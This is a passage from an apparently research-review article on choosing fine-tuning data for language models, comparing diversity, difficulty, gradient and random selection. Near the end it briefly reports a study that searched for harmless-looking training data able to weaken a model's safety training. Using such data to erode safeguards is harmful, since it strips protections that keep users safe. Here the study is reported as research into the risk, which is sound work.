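| Equal numbers from clusters | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| K-centre | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Facility location | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Random | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Similarity threshold | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 100 examples, repeated | −1.35 | −0.43 |

Extreme repetition clearly did harm, but the benefit of further diversity depended on the model. Every diversity rule beat random selection with Qwen. With Llama, the best rule raised the MT-Bench score only from 6.18 to 6.33, and the similarity threshold did worse than random selection.

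### Coverage against difficulty

Pandia and colleagues tested whether selecting difficult examples sacrifices coverage. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA (reading comprehension). They ranked examples by five difficulty scores:

- **Perplexity:** how unpredictable the model finds the answer.
- **Confidence:** the average probability the model gives the correct answer over the training epochs. Low values count as difficult.
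- **Variability:** how much that probability changes between epochs.
- **Variance of gradients (VoG):** how much the effect of the input words on the model's output scores changes between epochs.
- **Pointwise V-usable information (PVI):** how much the question helps predict the answer, comparing a model fine-tuned on questions and answers with one fine-tuned on answers alone. Low values count as difficult.

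Accuracy also plateaued at or before half the data when examples were selected at random. Variability was among the best difficulty scores on Social IQa, and VoG was the best on the other two datasets. Random selection was competitive throughout and often beat all five difficulty scores. Pandia and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that difficulty scores "always fall behind random selection", but in the later version they wrote that the scores often fail to outperform it.

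The scores also take a lot of compute. All except perplexity require the full training run that selection is meant to avoid, and PVI requires two.

To measure coverage, the researchers represented each example by its last hidden state and grouped the examples into $k$ clusters. They then compared $P$, the share of the full dataset in each cluster, with $Q$, the share of the selected subset, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

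$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

The divergence is zero if the subset keeps the dataset's proportions. If the dataset has two equal clusters and the whole subset comes from one of them, the divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms.

Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every setting, and lower divergence went with higher accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Pandia and colleagues conclude that random sampling works well because it preserves coverage that is lost when selecting by difficulty score. Random sampling roughly preserves proportions by design, so its low divergence is expected. The correlations are more informative, but they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will usually have both lower divergence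 and higher accuracy than one with 1%, so part of the correlation probably comes from size. The researchers say they have not established causation.

They also tried selecting for coverage directly, by dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted and drawing one example at random from each. On the three question datasets, this did about as well as random selection. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster did not help, and it lowered accuracy when the subsets were small.

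Coverage should matter more in a mixed pool, where a small random sample can miss whole areas. The researchers therefore trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3:

| Benchmark (score with all 50,000) | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (62.2) | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| | Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
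| BBH (48.5) | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| | Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (45.9) | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| | Coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Coverage had the highest score in 10 of the 15 comparisons, counting the difficulty scores too, but it lost to random selection by almost five points on HumanEval with 5% of the data. These results are more mixed than Pandia and colleagues suggest when they write that coverage consistently beat every other method here.

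Selecting examples by some difficulty scores worked far worse. A model fine-tuned on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval. Poor coverage could explain this, but so could response length, since high-perplexity examples tend to have very short responses and these benchmarks require written-out reasoning or code. On MMLU, where a single letter is enough, training on the same 500 examples gave a score of 61.6, slightly better than random selection.

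### Which kind of diversity?

All of these methods depend on how they represent the examples. Word problems about bakers, tanks and trains have varied embeddings even if they all need the same calculation.

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether diversity in gradients is a better guide. They had Qwen 2.5 72B generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). From these they drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity and trained a model on each, using Llama 3.2 1B for mathematics and the smaller DeBERTa for inference. Drawing each task's subsets from one pool kept the quality of the examples similar.

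Their measure, G-Vendi, uses the gradient of each example under a small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. It scales every gradient to length 1 and calculates

$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the gradients' total spread along the $i$-th independent direction (an eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products, divided by the number of examples). The result is roughly the number of distinct examples. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and 3 for three gradients at right angles. If two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the score is 1.89.

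The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on seven benchmarks that differ from the data used to generate the pool. The embedding measure applies the same formula to vectors from a 7-billion-parameter embedding model.

| Diversity measure | Mathematics | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (G-Vendi) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 0.74 | 0.66 |
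| Skills named by a language model | 0.81 | – |

Gradients were the best guide in both tasks, although their lead over embeddings was small in inference. The researchers then separated variety of topic from variety of reasoning. They generated one mathematics dataset from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people, which vary the setting), and another from 100 problems and 10,000 personas. After training on 10,000 examples from one dataset or the other, models scored 54.8 on unseen benchmarks with the dataset that had more problems and 38.2 with the one that had more personas. G-Vendi ranked the two datasets correctly (63.2 to 51.9), while the embedding measure wrongly put the persona dataset ahead (24.5 to 22.0). The better dataset also drew on 100 times as many benchmark problems, so it may have had advantages besides varied reasoning.

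Individual examples fit this pattern. For a problem about three children's Pokémon cards, the nearest neighbour by embedding was also about Pokémon cards. The nearest neighbour by gradient was about lemons but had a very similar solution.

Embeddings may be a better guide when the goal is a general assistant. Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing diversity measures on the datasets from their selection experiments. Vocabulary measures had a slight negative correlation with performance, while some embedding measures did well on one model and badly on another. Facility location, for example, had a correlation of 0.77 with Llama's results but only 0.08 with Qwen's. Their own measure, NovelSum, also uses embeddings and had correlations of 0.97 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. It adds up the distances between examples, giving more weight to near neighbours. It also increases distances in dense regions,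 because mathematics or code examples can look alike and still teach different things. These correlations may be inflated, since some datasets came from single sources such as Alpaca and Dolly, which differ in quality as well as diversity. NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings, and removing the extra weight on near neighbours lowered the Llama correlation to 0.55.

Results from pretraining also suggest that gradients are more useful than embeddings for measuring diversity. *Spokes* (2026) reports that on large corpora, embedding diversity soon stops distinguishing between subsets, while gradient diversity continues to do so. But selecting for gradient diversity alone raised average benchmark scores by only about half a point.

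Model activations are a third option. MADS runs each instruction through a language model and records which neurons respond strongly to each token in several layers. Each such group of neurons becomes a tag. It then discards rare tags and, for each remaining tag and level of activation, selects the instruction with the most distinct tags. Bai and colleagues focus on coverage partly because earlier work on pools of over a million examples found that diversity matters more than quality.

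Bai and colleagues used MADS with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to select 15% of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. Across six benchmarks, scores were on average 5.1% higher than with the full pool. With ClusterClip, which samples from embedding clusters, they were 1.3% higher. The two subsets had similar average similarity between embeddings (0.25 and 0.24), but the MADS subset covered 757,000 tags and the ClusterClip subset 425,000. Bai and colleagues suggest that this broader coverage explains the better results.

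There are two reasons to doubt this. First, about half of the 5.1% comes from HumanEval, where the gain is roughly four more problems solved out of 164. Without HumanEval, the average gains are 3.0% for MADS and 2.6% for ClusterClip. Second, MADS selects longer instructions, and a random subset with the same instruction lengths gained 2.3%. Covering the tags with randomly chosen instructions, instead of the most complex ones, gained 2.0%, so activation coverage by itself did no better than random selection with matching lengths.

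*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a task's relevant features that a dataset activates. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. In detecting toxic text, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with performance, while word, syntax and embedding diversity correlated only weakly. The comparison gives the new measure an advantage, because it uses task data and a language model to judge which features are relevant, while ordinary diversity measures use no information about the task. The researchers doubt that features from a single layer are enough for complex reasoning.

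### When narrow data may be better

Covering the whole pool leaves less room for examples of the one skill a developer wants to teach. If that skill is arithmetic and arithmetic problems make up 1% of the pool, a representative subset of 10,000 examples contains only about 100 of them. The other 9,900 examples may still help indirectly.

Jung and colleagues provide some indirect support for this objection. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their mathematics models often did better when trained on 10,000 varied examples than on 100,000 less varied ones. They also tested the models on GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks whose problems had served as examples for generating the pool. There, diversity mattered less and the number of training examples mattered more, so small varied datasets were less likely to beat larger ones. Very low diversity still hurt performance on these two benchmarks, but raising it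 beyond a moderate level didn't reliably help. Every subset consisted of mathematics problems from the same pool, so the experiment didn't directly test narrow data.

Training data can also be too narrow. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, a subset containing only GSM8K problems of similar length gave worse GSM8K results than one with varied lengths and general instructions. Jung and colleagues propose measuring diversity together with relevance to the target. For arithmetic, that would mean choosing word problems that need different calculations, regardless of how varied their stories are.

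## The case for random sampling

A random subset of reasonable size contains roughly what the pool contains, in roughly the same proportions. If one kind of example makes up a share $s$ of the pool, a random draw of $B$ examples will include about $sB$ of them. The probability of missing that kind entirely is about

$$(1-s)^B \approx e^{-sB}$$

A random sample of 10,000 examples will include about ten of a kind that makes up 0.1% of the pool, and the chance of including none is less than 1 in 20,000. Coverage is less certain for rarer material and smaller budgets. The Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million examples includes LIMA's 1,030 pairs. A random sample of 10,000 has a 17% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 500 has a 92% chance.

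Random sampling doesn't favor any surface feature. Selecting the highest-scoring examples in a pool magnifies any flaw in the score. The top 1% by perplexity, for example, may be almost all one-word answers. A random subset will still include some of the pool's wrong answers and near-duplicates, but it doesn't concentrate them.

Balancing difficulty against variety doesn't always fix a biased score. Pandia and colleagues, who attribute random sampling's success to its coverage, also tested D² pruning, which is designed to balance the two. It was sometimes the best method on Social IQa. On their other two datasets, it did worse than random selection when the subsets were small, and sometimes much worse than the model without fine-tuning.

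### Six methods against five random draws

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on pools much larger than those typically used to develop them. One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million mostly machine-generated pairs from 16 sources. The other was 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT from WildChat. The researchers selected 10,000 examples from each pool and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on them. For comparison, they trained five more models per setting, each on a different random draw.

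LESS and IFD were two of the six methods. The others were:

- **SelectIT:** the model rates each example in response to several differently worded prompts, and examples with high, confident and consistent ratings rank first.
- **Cross-entropy:** examples with the highest total loss rank first, which favours long responses.
- **DiverseEvol:** k-centre selection in several rounds, with the model retrained after each round.
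- **ZIP:** the greedy search for the set of examples that compresses least.

Each score below is an average over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and two versions of the IFEval score. The last row shows a rule the researchers tried afterwards.

| Selection method | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (range of five) | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
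| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Longest in each cluster | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |

None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92, but the test had little chance of detecting a difference. As Xia, Yu and colleagues describe it, the test compares a method's scores on the separate benchmarks with those of the random models. One model's scores can range from below 40 to above 80 across benchmarks, which makes a gain of a point or two very hard to detect. Testing the averages wouldn't have helped much, because with one run per method and five random runs, the p-value couldn't be below 1/6 even if a method beat every random model.

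In 5 of the 24 comparisons, the selection method beat all five models trained on randomly drawn examples, and in 10 it lost to all five. A method no better or worse than random selection would rank first of the six models about one time in six, and last equally often, which is four times each in 24 comparisons. Five wins is close to what chance would produce, but ten losses is too many to be chance alone.

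Selection sometimes did much worse than random sampling. Fine-tuning Qwen2 on the cross-entropy subset of OpenHermes lowered its GSM8K score from 72.4 to 55.0, while every random subset raised it above 81. IFD chose very short instructions from OpenHermes, averaging 42 tokens.

The result for LESS is weak evidence about targeted selection. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a model that was good at everything, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the query set. LESS was therefore selecting examples that resembled the pool in general, which random sampling provides without any scoring.

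To test whether a lack of variety was the problem, the researchers divided OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, using LESS, IFD, SelectIT and cross-entropy with both Llama 3 and Qwen2. This raised six of the eight results, by as much as 4.9 points for cross-entropy with Llama 3, but all eight remained below the random average. Taking the longest examples from each cluster, one of the simplest rules, was the only method here that clearly beat random sampling in general selection. With Llama 3 it beat every random draw from both pools, but with Qwen2 it did no better than random selection.

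### Rankings that change with the budget and the benchmark

A selection method might look good in one setting and fail in another. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested for this in *Chasing Random* by training LLaMA 7B in over 60 configurations. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, Evol-Instruct and a trimmed version of FLAN, a large collection of older language tasks. The selection methods were AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and choosing the longest responses. For comparison, they also trained models on three random draws.

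On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank as the number of selected examples grew from 5,000 to 10,000. IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples from Dolly but the worst for choosing 10,000, so a developer who tested the methods at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger.

Part of this instability is probably noise. Diddee and Ippolito used 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three points. Dolly also has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half their examples, which leaves less room for a real difference between methods. Noise is still a problem for anyone choosing a method from tests of this size.

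The ranking of methods also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on average across a wider set of tasks. Results on AlpacaEval and IFEval, both meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, were barely correlated at the smallest budget and almost negatively correlated at the largest. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which response follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every subset.

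One control experiment suggests that the selection methods do detect something useful. Random subsets drawn only from the examples that none of the methods had chosen did worse than every other subset in most of the evaluations. An ordinary random draw includes some of the examples that the methods select, which may be enough to make it competitive.

### Selection that costs more than training

Random sampling takes almost no computation, so another method has to improve the model enough to justify its cost. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of AlpaGasus from API fees and the cost of the other methods from the price of renting a machine with eight graphics processors.

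| Pool | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000 pairs) | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Evol-Instruct (196,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

Selecting from Alpaca by IFD cost seven times as much as training on all of it. At the same rate, training on 10,000 random pairs would cost about $3. AlpaGasus cost less than full training on every pool, but only slightly less on three of them. The cost of selection hardly depends on how many examples are chosen, because each method has to score the whole pool first.

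The figure for IFD probably reflects slow code more than the method. Computing the losses for 1,000 examples took 15 minutes, while training on 1,000 Alpaca examples for three epochs took just over two. Based on the number of operations, scoring should instead take about a third as much computation as three epochs of training, because IFD needs roughly three forward passes per example and a forward pass takes about a third as much computation as a training step. Software made an even bigger difference for DEITA, whose scorer needed two hours for 1,000 examples with ordinary code and two minutes with vLLM, a library for running language models quickly.

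Some methods are still slow on large pools. In experiments by Xia, Yu and colleagues, DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight A100 processors, and ZIP took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. The team gave up on another method, Nuggets, because it would have needed over 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

### Comparing methods at equal total compute

Comparing subsets of the same size ignores the cost of choosing them. Yin and Rush (2025), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, instead set a limit $K$ on the compute for selection and training together:

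$$C_{\text{train}}(\mathcal{S}) + \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}} C_{\text{score}}(z) \le K$$

The first term grows with the size of the subset, while the second covers the whole pool. They trained over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on subsets containing 2.5% to 100% of a pool, using the same four source datasets as the LESS experiments. They tested the models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval.

With Llama 2 7B, one epoch of training on the whole pool takes about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. On that scale, the selection costs are:

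| Method | Operations for selection | Equivalent in epochs on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | $10^8$ | Almost 0 |
| Small embedding model | $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.33 |
| LESS | $8.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 1.8 |

A developer who planned to select 10% of the pool by perplexity could train on a random 43% for the same compute. The compute required for LESS scoring alone would be enough to train on the whole pool almost twice.

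When Yin and Rush counted only the training compute, LESS consistently gave the best results. When they also counted selection, BM25 and embeddings beat perplexity and LESS with the 7B and 13B models. The expensive methods overtook the cheap ones only with Llama 2 70B, for which the 7B model did the scoring. To estimate where this happens, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's results:

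$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar{P} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|\mathcal{D}|)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $\bar{P}$ is the highest attainable score, and $C(k)$ is the total compute for selecting and training on $k$ examples. A method with a larger $\lambda$ improves performance faster as compute increases. Extending the curves suggests that selecting by perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about five times the size of the scoring model, and selecting by gradients when it is about ten times the size.

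These ratios depend on some debatable assumptions. The curve gives every method the same ceiling, the score after one epoch on the full pool, so it excludes the possibility that a subset trains a better model. Training for only one epoch also makes the compute used for selection look large relative to the training it replaces. With four epochs, scoring would take the same compute, but the training it replaces would take four times as much.

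LESS can reuse its stored gradients, so a developer who trains many specialised models can spread the computation over all of them. With Llama 2 7B and MMLU, LESS matched the best alternatives after 10 tasks and passed them after 20.

Yin and Rush are often cited alongside the other two studies, but they recommend selection methods that use little compute, not random sampling. Their results are evidence against random sampling wherever BM25 improves on it, since BM25 also takes almost no compute.

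### A method that improves with a larger pool

The strongest evidence against random sampling comes from Ivison and colleagues. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples selected for each of seven tasks, the six benchmarks described earlier plus SQuAD, which tests finding answers in Wikipedia passages. They selected examples both from the full Tülu 2 pool of 5.8 million pairs and from a sample of 200,000 of those pairs. RDS+, which compares averaged hidden states, did best with both pools.

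| Selection method | Uses the query set? | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | No | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | No | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | No | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | No | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | No | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Yes | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR-base | Yes | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | Yes | 44.2 | Not run |
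| RDS+ | Yes | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The budget stayed at 10,000 examples, so selection from the larger pool was stricter, taking the top 0.17% instead of the top 5%. The extra candidates include better matches if the selection score is good, but if it is biased, they include more extreme cases of the bias. IFD, for example, selected many examples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its selections gave good AlpacaEval scores with both pools, but its SQuAD score was 57.9 with the small pool and 46.6 with the large one, compared with about 83.5 for uniform random sampling.

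The gain for RDS+ was uneven. Its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 on GSM8K and from 42.3 to 53.5 on AlpacaEval, which together account for 85% of the average improvement. It rose by 2.6 points on TyDiQA and by less than one point on each of the other four benchmarks. Compared with the better of the two random baselines for each task, RDS+ with the large pool led by 24.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.5 on GSM8K, but by less than a point on MMLU and BBH.

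Ivison and colleagues also selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 50.9 and GTR embeddings averaged 48.0. Balanced random sampling averaged 47.5, higher than every other automatic method, and uniform random sampling averaged 44.5.

RDS+ had a smaller lead over random sampling with a newer model and pool. When each method selected 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool to train Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for balanced and 74.6 for uniform random sampling. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, uniform random sampling scored higher, 81.2 to 77.6. Searching for examples of a skill helps less when the pool already has many of them. More than half of this pool comes from one mathematics dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, so a uniform draw already contains about half a million mathematics problems.

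### When the scoring pays for itself

RDS+ has to process the whole pool, so its cost matters most when the subset is small. Ivison and colleagues estimated the compute for a model with $N$ parameters, a pool of $P$ examples and a budget of $B$, assuming 2,048 tokens per example and two epochs of training:

$$C_{\text{random}} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6N \cdot B, \qquad C_{\text{RDS+}} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 2N \cdot P + 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6N \cdot B$$

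By these formulas, scoring the pool takes as much compute as training on $P/3$ more examples, or 1.9 million for the Tülu 2 pool. With a budget of 10,000 training examples, selection uses over 99% of the compute. RDS+ became worthwhile from about 326,000 selected examples. Selecting and training on that many takes as much compute as training on 2.3 million random examples, but it produced a better model.

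This break-even point varies. The formula seems to count two passes over the pool, although RDS+ needs only one, so selection may become worthwhile earlier than estimated. A smaller scoring model or reused vectors would further reduce the compute needed for selection, while a larger pool would increase it. LESS would need far more compute. By the same accounting, scoring all 5.8 million pairs at three checkpoints takes as much compute as training on 8.7 million, which is why the researchers didn't run it.

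### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing general selection with targeted selection. Diddee and Ippolito studied only general methods, and Xia, Yu and colleagues gave LESS no real target. Ivison and colleagues found that perplexity and IFD, which ignore the query set, did worse than balanced random sampling with both pools. With the large pool, all three methods that used the query set outperformed balanced random sampling. Diddee and Ippolito suggest that selection is more useful when the developer knows what the model is for.

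This division has exceptions. Li, Wang and colleagues found that their general method, ADG, beat random selection with two models and three pools, and they report similar gains with a pool of Chinese instructions. Targeted methods can also do worse than random sampling. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the benchmark queries with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, RDS+'s average with the Tülu 3 pool fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below random sampling. With the Tülu 2 pool, it still averaged 50.4.

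Using a query set to choose examples adds little if the pool already resembles the target. *Train on Validation (ToV)* selected 8,192 examples and measured the loss on the target. Its method beat random selection only slightly when the pool and the target both came from the same dataset, Slim Orca. A random draw from such a pool is already a sample of the target. The budget also matters. Nayak and colleagues found that random subsets often did worse than targeted ones at small budgets but matched or beat many of them as the budget grew.

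The effect of pool size is hard to separate from the effect of the pool's contents. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a gradient-based method consistently beat random subsets of Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 2 7B and 13B. Those pools are small, and each comes from a single source. Xia, Yu and colleagues conclude that such gains disappear in pools of a million examples, but their large pools also came from different sources. Ivison and colleagues tested size more cleanly, because their small pool was a sample of their large one. They found that a larger pool can help or hurt, depending on the score used to select examples.

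The way RDS+ averages hidden states explains only a small part of the disagreement. Selection with last-token vectors did worse than random selection in the LESS experiments. In Ivison and colleagues' tests with the small pool, RDS+ beat balanced random sampling by four points, but averaging over all tokens accounts for only about one of those points. The selection rule may matter more, since the LESS experiments used the doubly greedy rule and Ivison and colleagues used round-robin. Selection by hidden states did poorly on TyDiQA in both sets of tests. With the small pool, even RDS+ scored slightly lower on it than uniform random sampling, at 52.3 compared with 52.7.

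### Training data from the target benchmarks

Selecting by similarity is easier if the pool contains the target benchmark's own training examples. A search for text like a GSM8K problem would then find other GSM8K problems, with the same style and answer format. Training on them is legitimate, but finding them doesn't show that the method can recognise the skill in unfamiliar text.

Ivison and colleagues don't report checking whether the Tülu 2 pool contains any of the benchmarks' training data. Some overlap is likely, because about 94% of the pool comes from FLAN or Open Orca, which both reuse questions from older language datasets.

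Overlap between the pool and GSM8K's training set could explain part of the jump on GSM8K. If the full pool contained all of the roughly 7,500 training problems, a uniform sample of 200,000 pairs would contain only about 260, so RDS+ would have had far more close matches to choose from in the full pool. Other word problems would produce the same pattern, and it's impossible to tell from the published scores which kind of problem was responsible. The 11-point rise on AlpacaEval needs a different explanation, because that benchmark has no training set.

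## Do similarity scores find the skill or the surface features?

A search that returns a benchmark's own training problems matches both the skill and the surface features, so it can't show which one the score depends on. Showing that requires examples that match the target in only one of the two. Xia and colleagues give such an example in support of LESS, which ranks candidates by how closely their gradients match the target's. They conclude that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that needs the same kind of reasoning.

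### One question in Bengali

The researchers took a single example from TyDiQA, consisting of a Bengali passage on the history of Bengal, the question "When was Bengal divided?" and the answer, 1905. They then looked at the top choice of three selection methods:

| Method | Task | Language | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Fill in the missing word in a sentence about cricket | Bengali | India |
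| RDS | Classify a hateful post as personal or not | Bengali | personal |
| LESS | Find in a passage the year of the first working quantum computer | English | 1998 |

BM25, which compares words, and RDS, which compares hidden states, both picked examples in the query's language, Bengali. Their other top choices were also in Bengali and came from tasks such as translation and sentiment classification. LESS picked an English example of the same task as the query.

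Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, picked this comparison by hand, and it shows only one query and one result per method. The result could also come from matching surface features. The query and LESS's choice both have a year as their answer, so a score that followed the form of the answer could have picked the same example, even though the digits are in different scripts. Comparing the scores of two other candidates would distinguish the two explanations. One is an English passage with a question that takes a paragraph to answer, which shares the query's task but not its answer format. The other is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" with no passage, which also has a year as its answer but is a different task. Xia and colleagues don't report this kind of comparison.

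They give two more examples, one of which supports their case a little. In that one, the query was an MMLU question about the value of a digit in a large number. RDS chose a story about a school bully, and LESS chose a problem about multiplying ratios. Both choices had a letter as the answer, so the answer format can't explain why LESS chose the mathematics problem.

The selections as a whole are harder to interpret. LESS selected mostly FLAN V2 examples for MMLU, Dolly examples for TyDiQA and examples from a dataset of worked reasoning for BBH. Xia and colleagues explain the use of FLAN V2 by MMLU's multiple-choice questions and the use of worked reasoning by BBH's step-by-step answers, but these are formats as much as skills. The length of the selected examples also varied with the target. They averaged 15 tokens for MMLU, 44 for TyDiQA and 101 for BBH, compared with 105 for random examples.

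### Varying the task and the format separately

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues published a controlled test. They took questions from five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading), GSM8K (arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). They then rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

- **Judgment:** True/False or Yes/No.
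- **Choice among four options:** labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
- **Structured text:** the answer wrapped in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data.

This gave 35 datasets. Some pairs share a task but differ in format, such as GSM8K with lettered options and GSM8K in JSON. Others share a format but differ in task, such as GSM8K and TriviaQA, both with lettered options.

For 64 examples from each dataset, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, so that two datasets wouldn't look similar just because their answers use the same letters. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets $A$ and $B$, and corrected for noise:

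$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

Here $\hat{c}(A,B)$ is the average similarity between the datasets, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average similarities within each. The correction matters because gradients of single examples are noisy. If the average similarity within each dataset is only 0.2, an average of 0.08 between them is fairly high, and the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

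Datasets with different tasks but the same class of answer had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of answer had a corrected similarity of about 0.0, as did those that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was already present in early pretraining checkpoints and persisted through instruction tuning.

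The result is strong evidence that gradient similarity doesn't detect a shared task across these formats. It leaves open whether similarity can detect one *within* a format. A corrected value of 1 would mean that two datasets push the model in the same direction overall, so 0.4 leaves plenty of room for differences between tasks. The gradient match that Jung and colleagues found between problems about Pokémon cards and lemons came from a pool made up entirely of mathematics problems with written solutions.

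Answers in these formats also show little of the skill. When a GSM8K problem has "True" or "B" as its answer, none of the arithmetic appears in the text the model learns to produce. In JSON, much of the answer is punctuation and labels that are the same for every question. A worked solution, a format Kim and colleagues didn't include, contains the calculation itself, so its gradient may depend more on the skill.

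### The formats in LESS's selections

Kim and colleagues also examined the subsets that Xia and colleagues had released, with 13,533 examples for each target and random seed. They used rules to sort the examples by answer format, then compared each format's share of the selection with its share of the pool. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Target | Matching format | Share of pool | Over-representation | Share of selection |
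|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A single letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | A short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The examples selected for each target were in that target's format more often than they would be by chance, even though the pool had no data from the three benchmarks. But the effect is smaller than the ratios suggest. LESS selected 5% of the pool, so a ratio of 3.7 means it selected about 18% of the letter-answer examples. These examples made up only about 3% of its selection for MMLU.

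For that target, the avoidance of long answers was a bigger effect. Long answers make up 68% of the pool, but LESS selected them at about a fifth of that rate. Together with the average length of 15 tokens, this suggests that LESS was selecting for short answers of any kind more than for letters.

The BBH ratio of 2.4 depends on the sorting rules, which missed most of the worked reasoning in the pool because it lacked certain marker phrases. When the researchers counted everything from the reasoning dataset as step-by-step, the ratio fell to 1.7. Step-by-step examples then made up nearly two thirds of the selection and were still the most over-represented format for BBH.

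Unlike the controlled experiment, these counts can't show whether LESS picked examples for their format or for the skill they teach. An example with written-out reasoning has BBH's format, but it may also teach reasoning.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) describes a related search for harmless-looking training data that weakens a model's safety training. The similarity search returned mainly two formats, lists and mathematics questions, neither of which has an obvious connection with harmful content.

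### Rewording the queries

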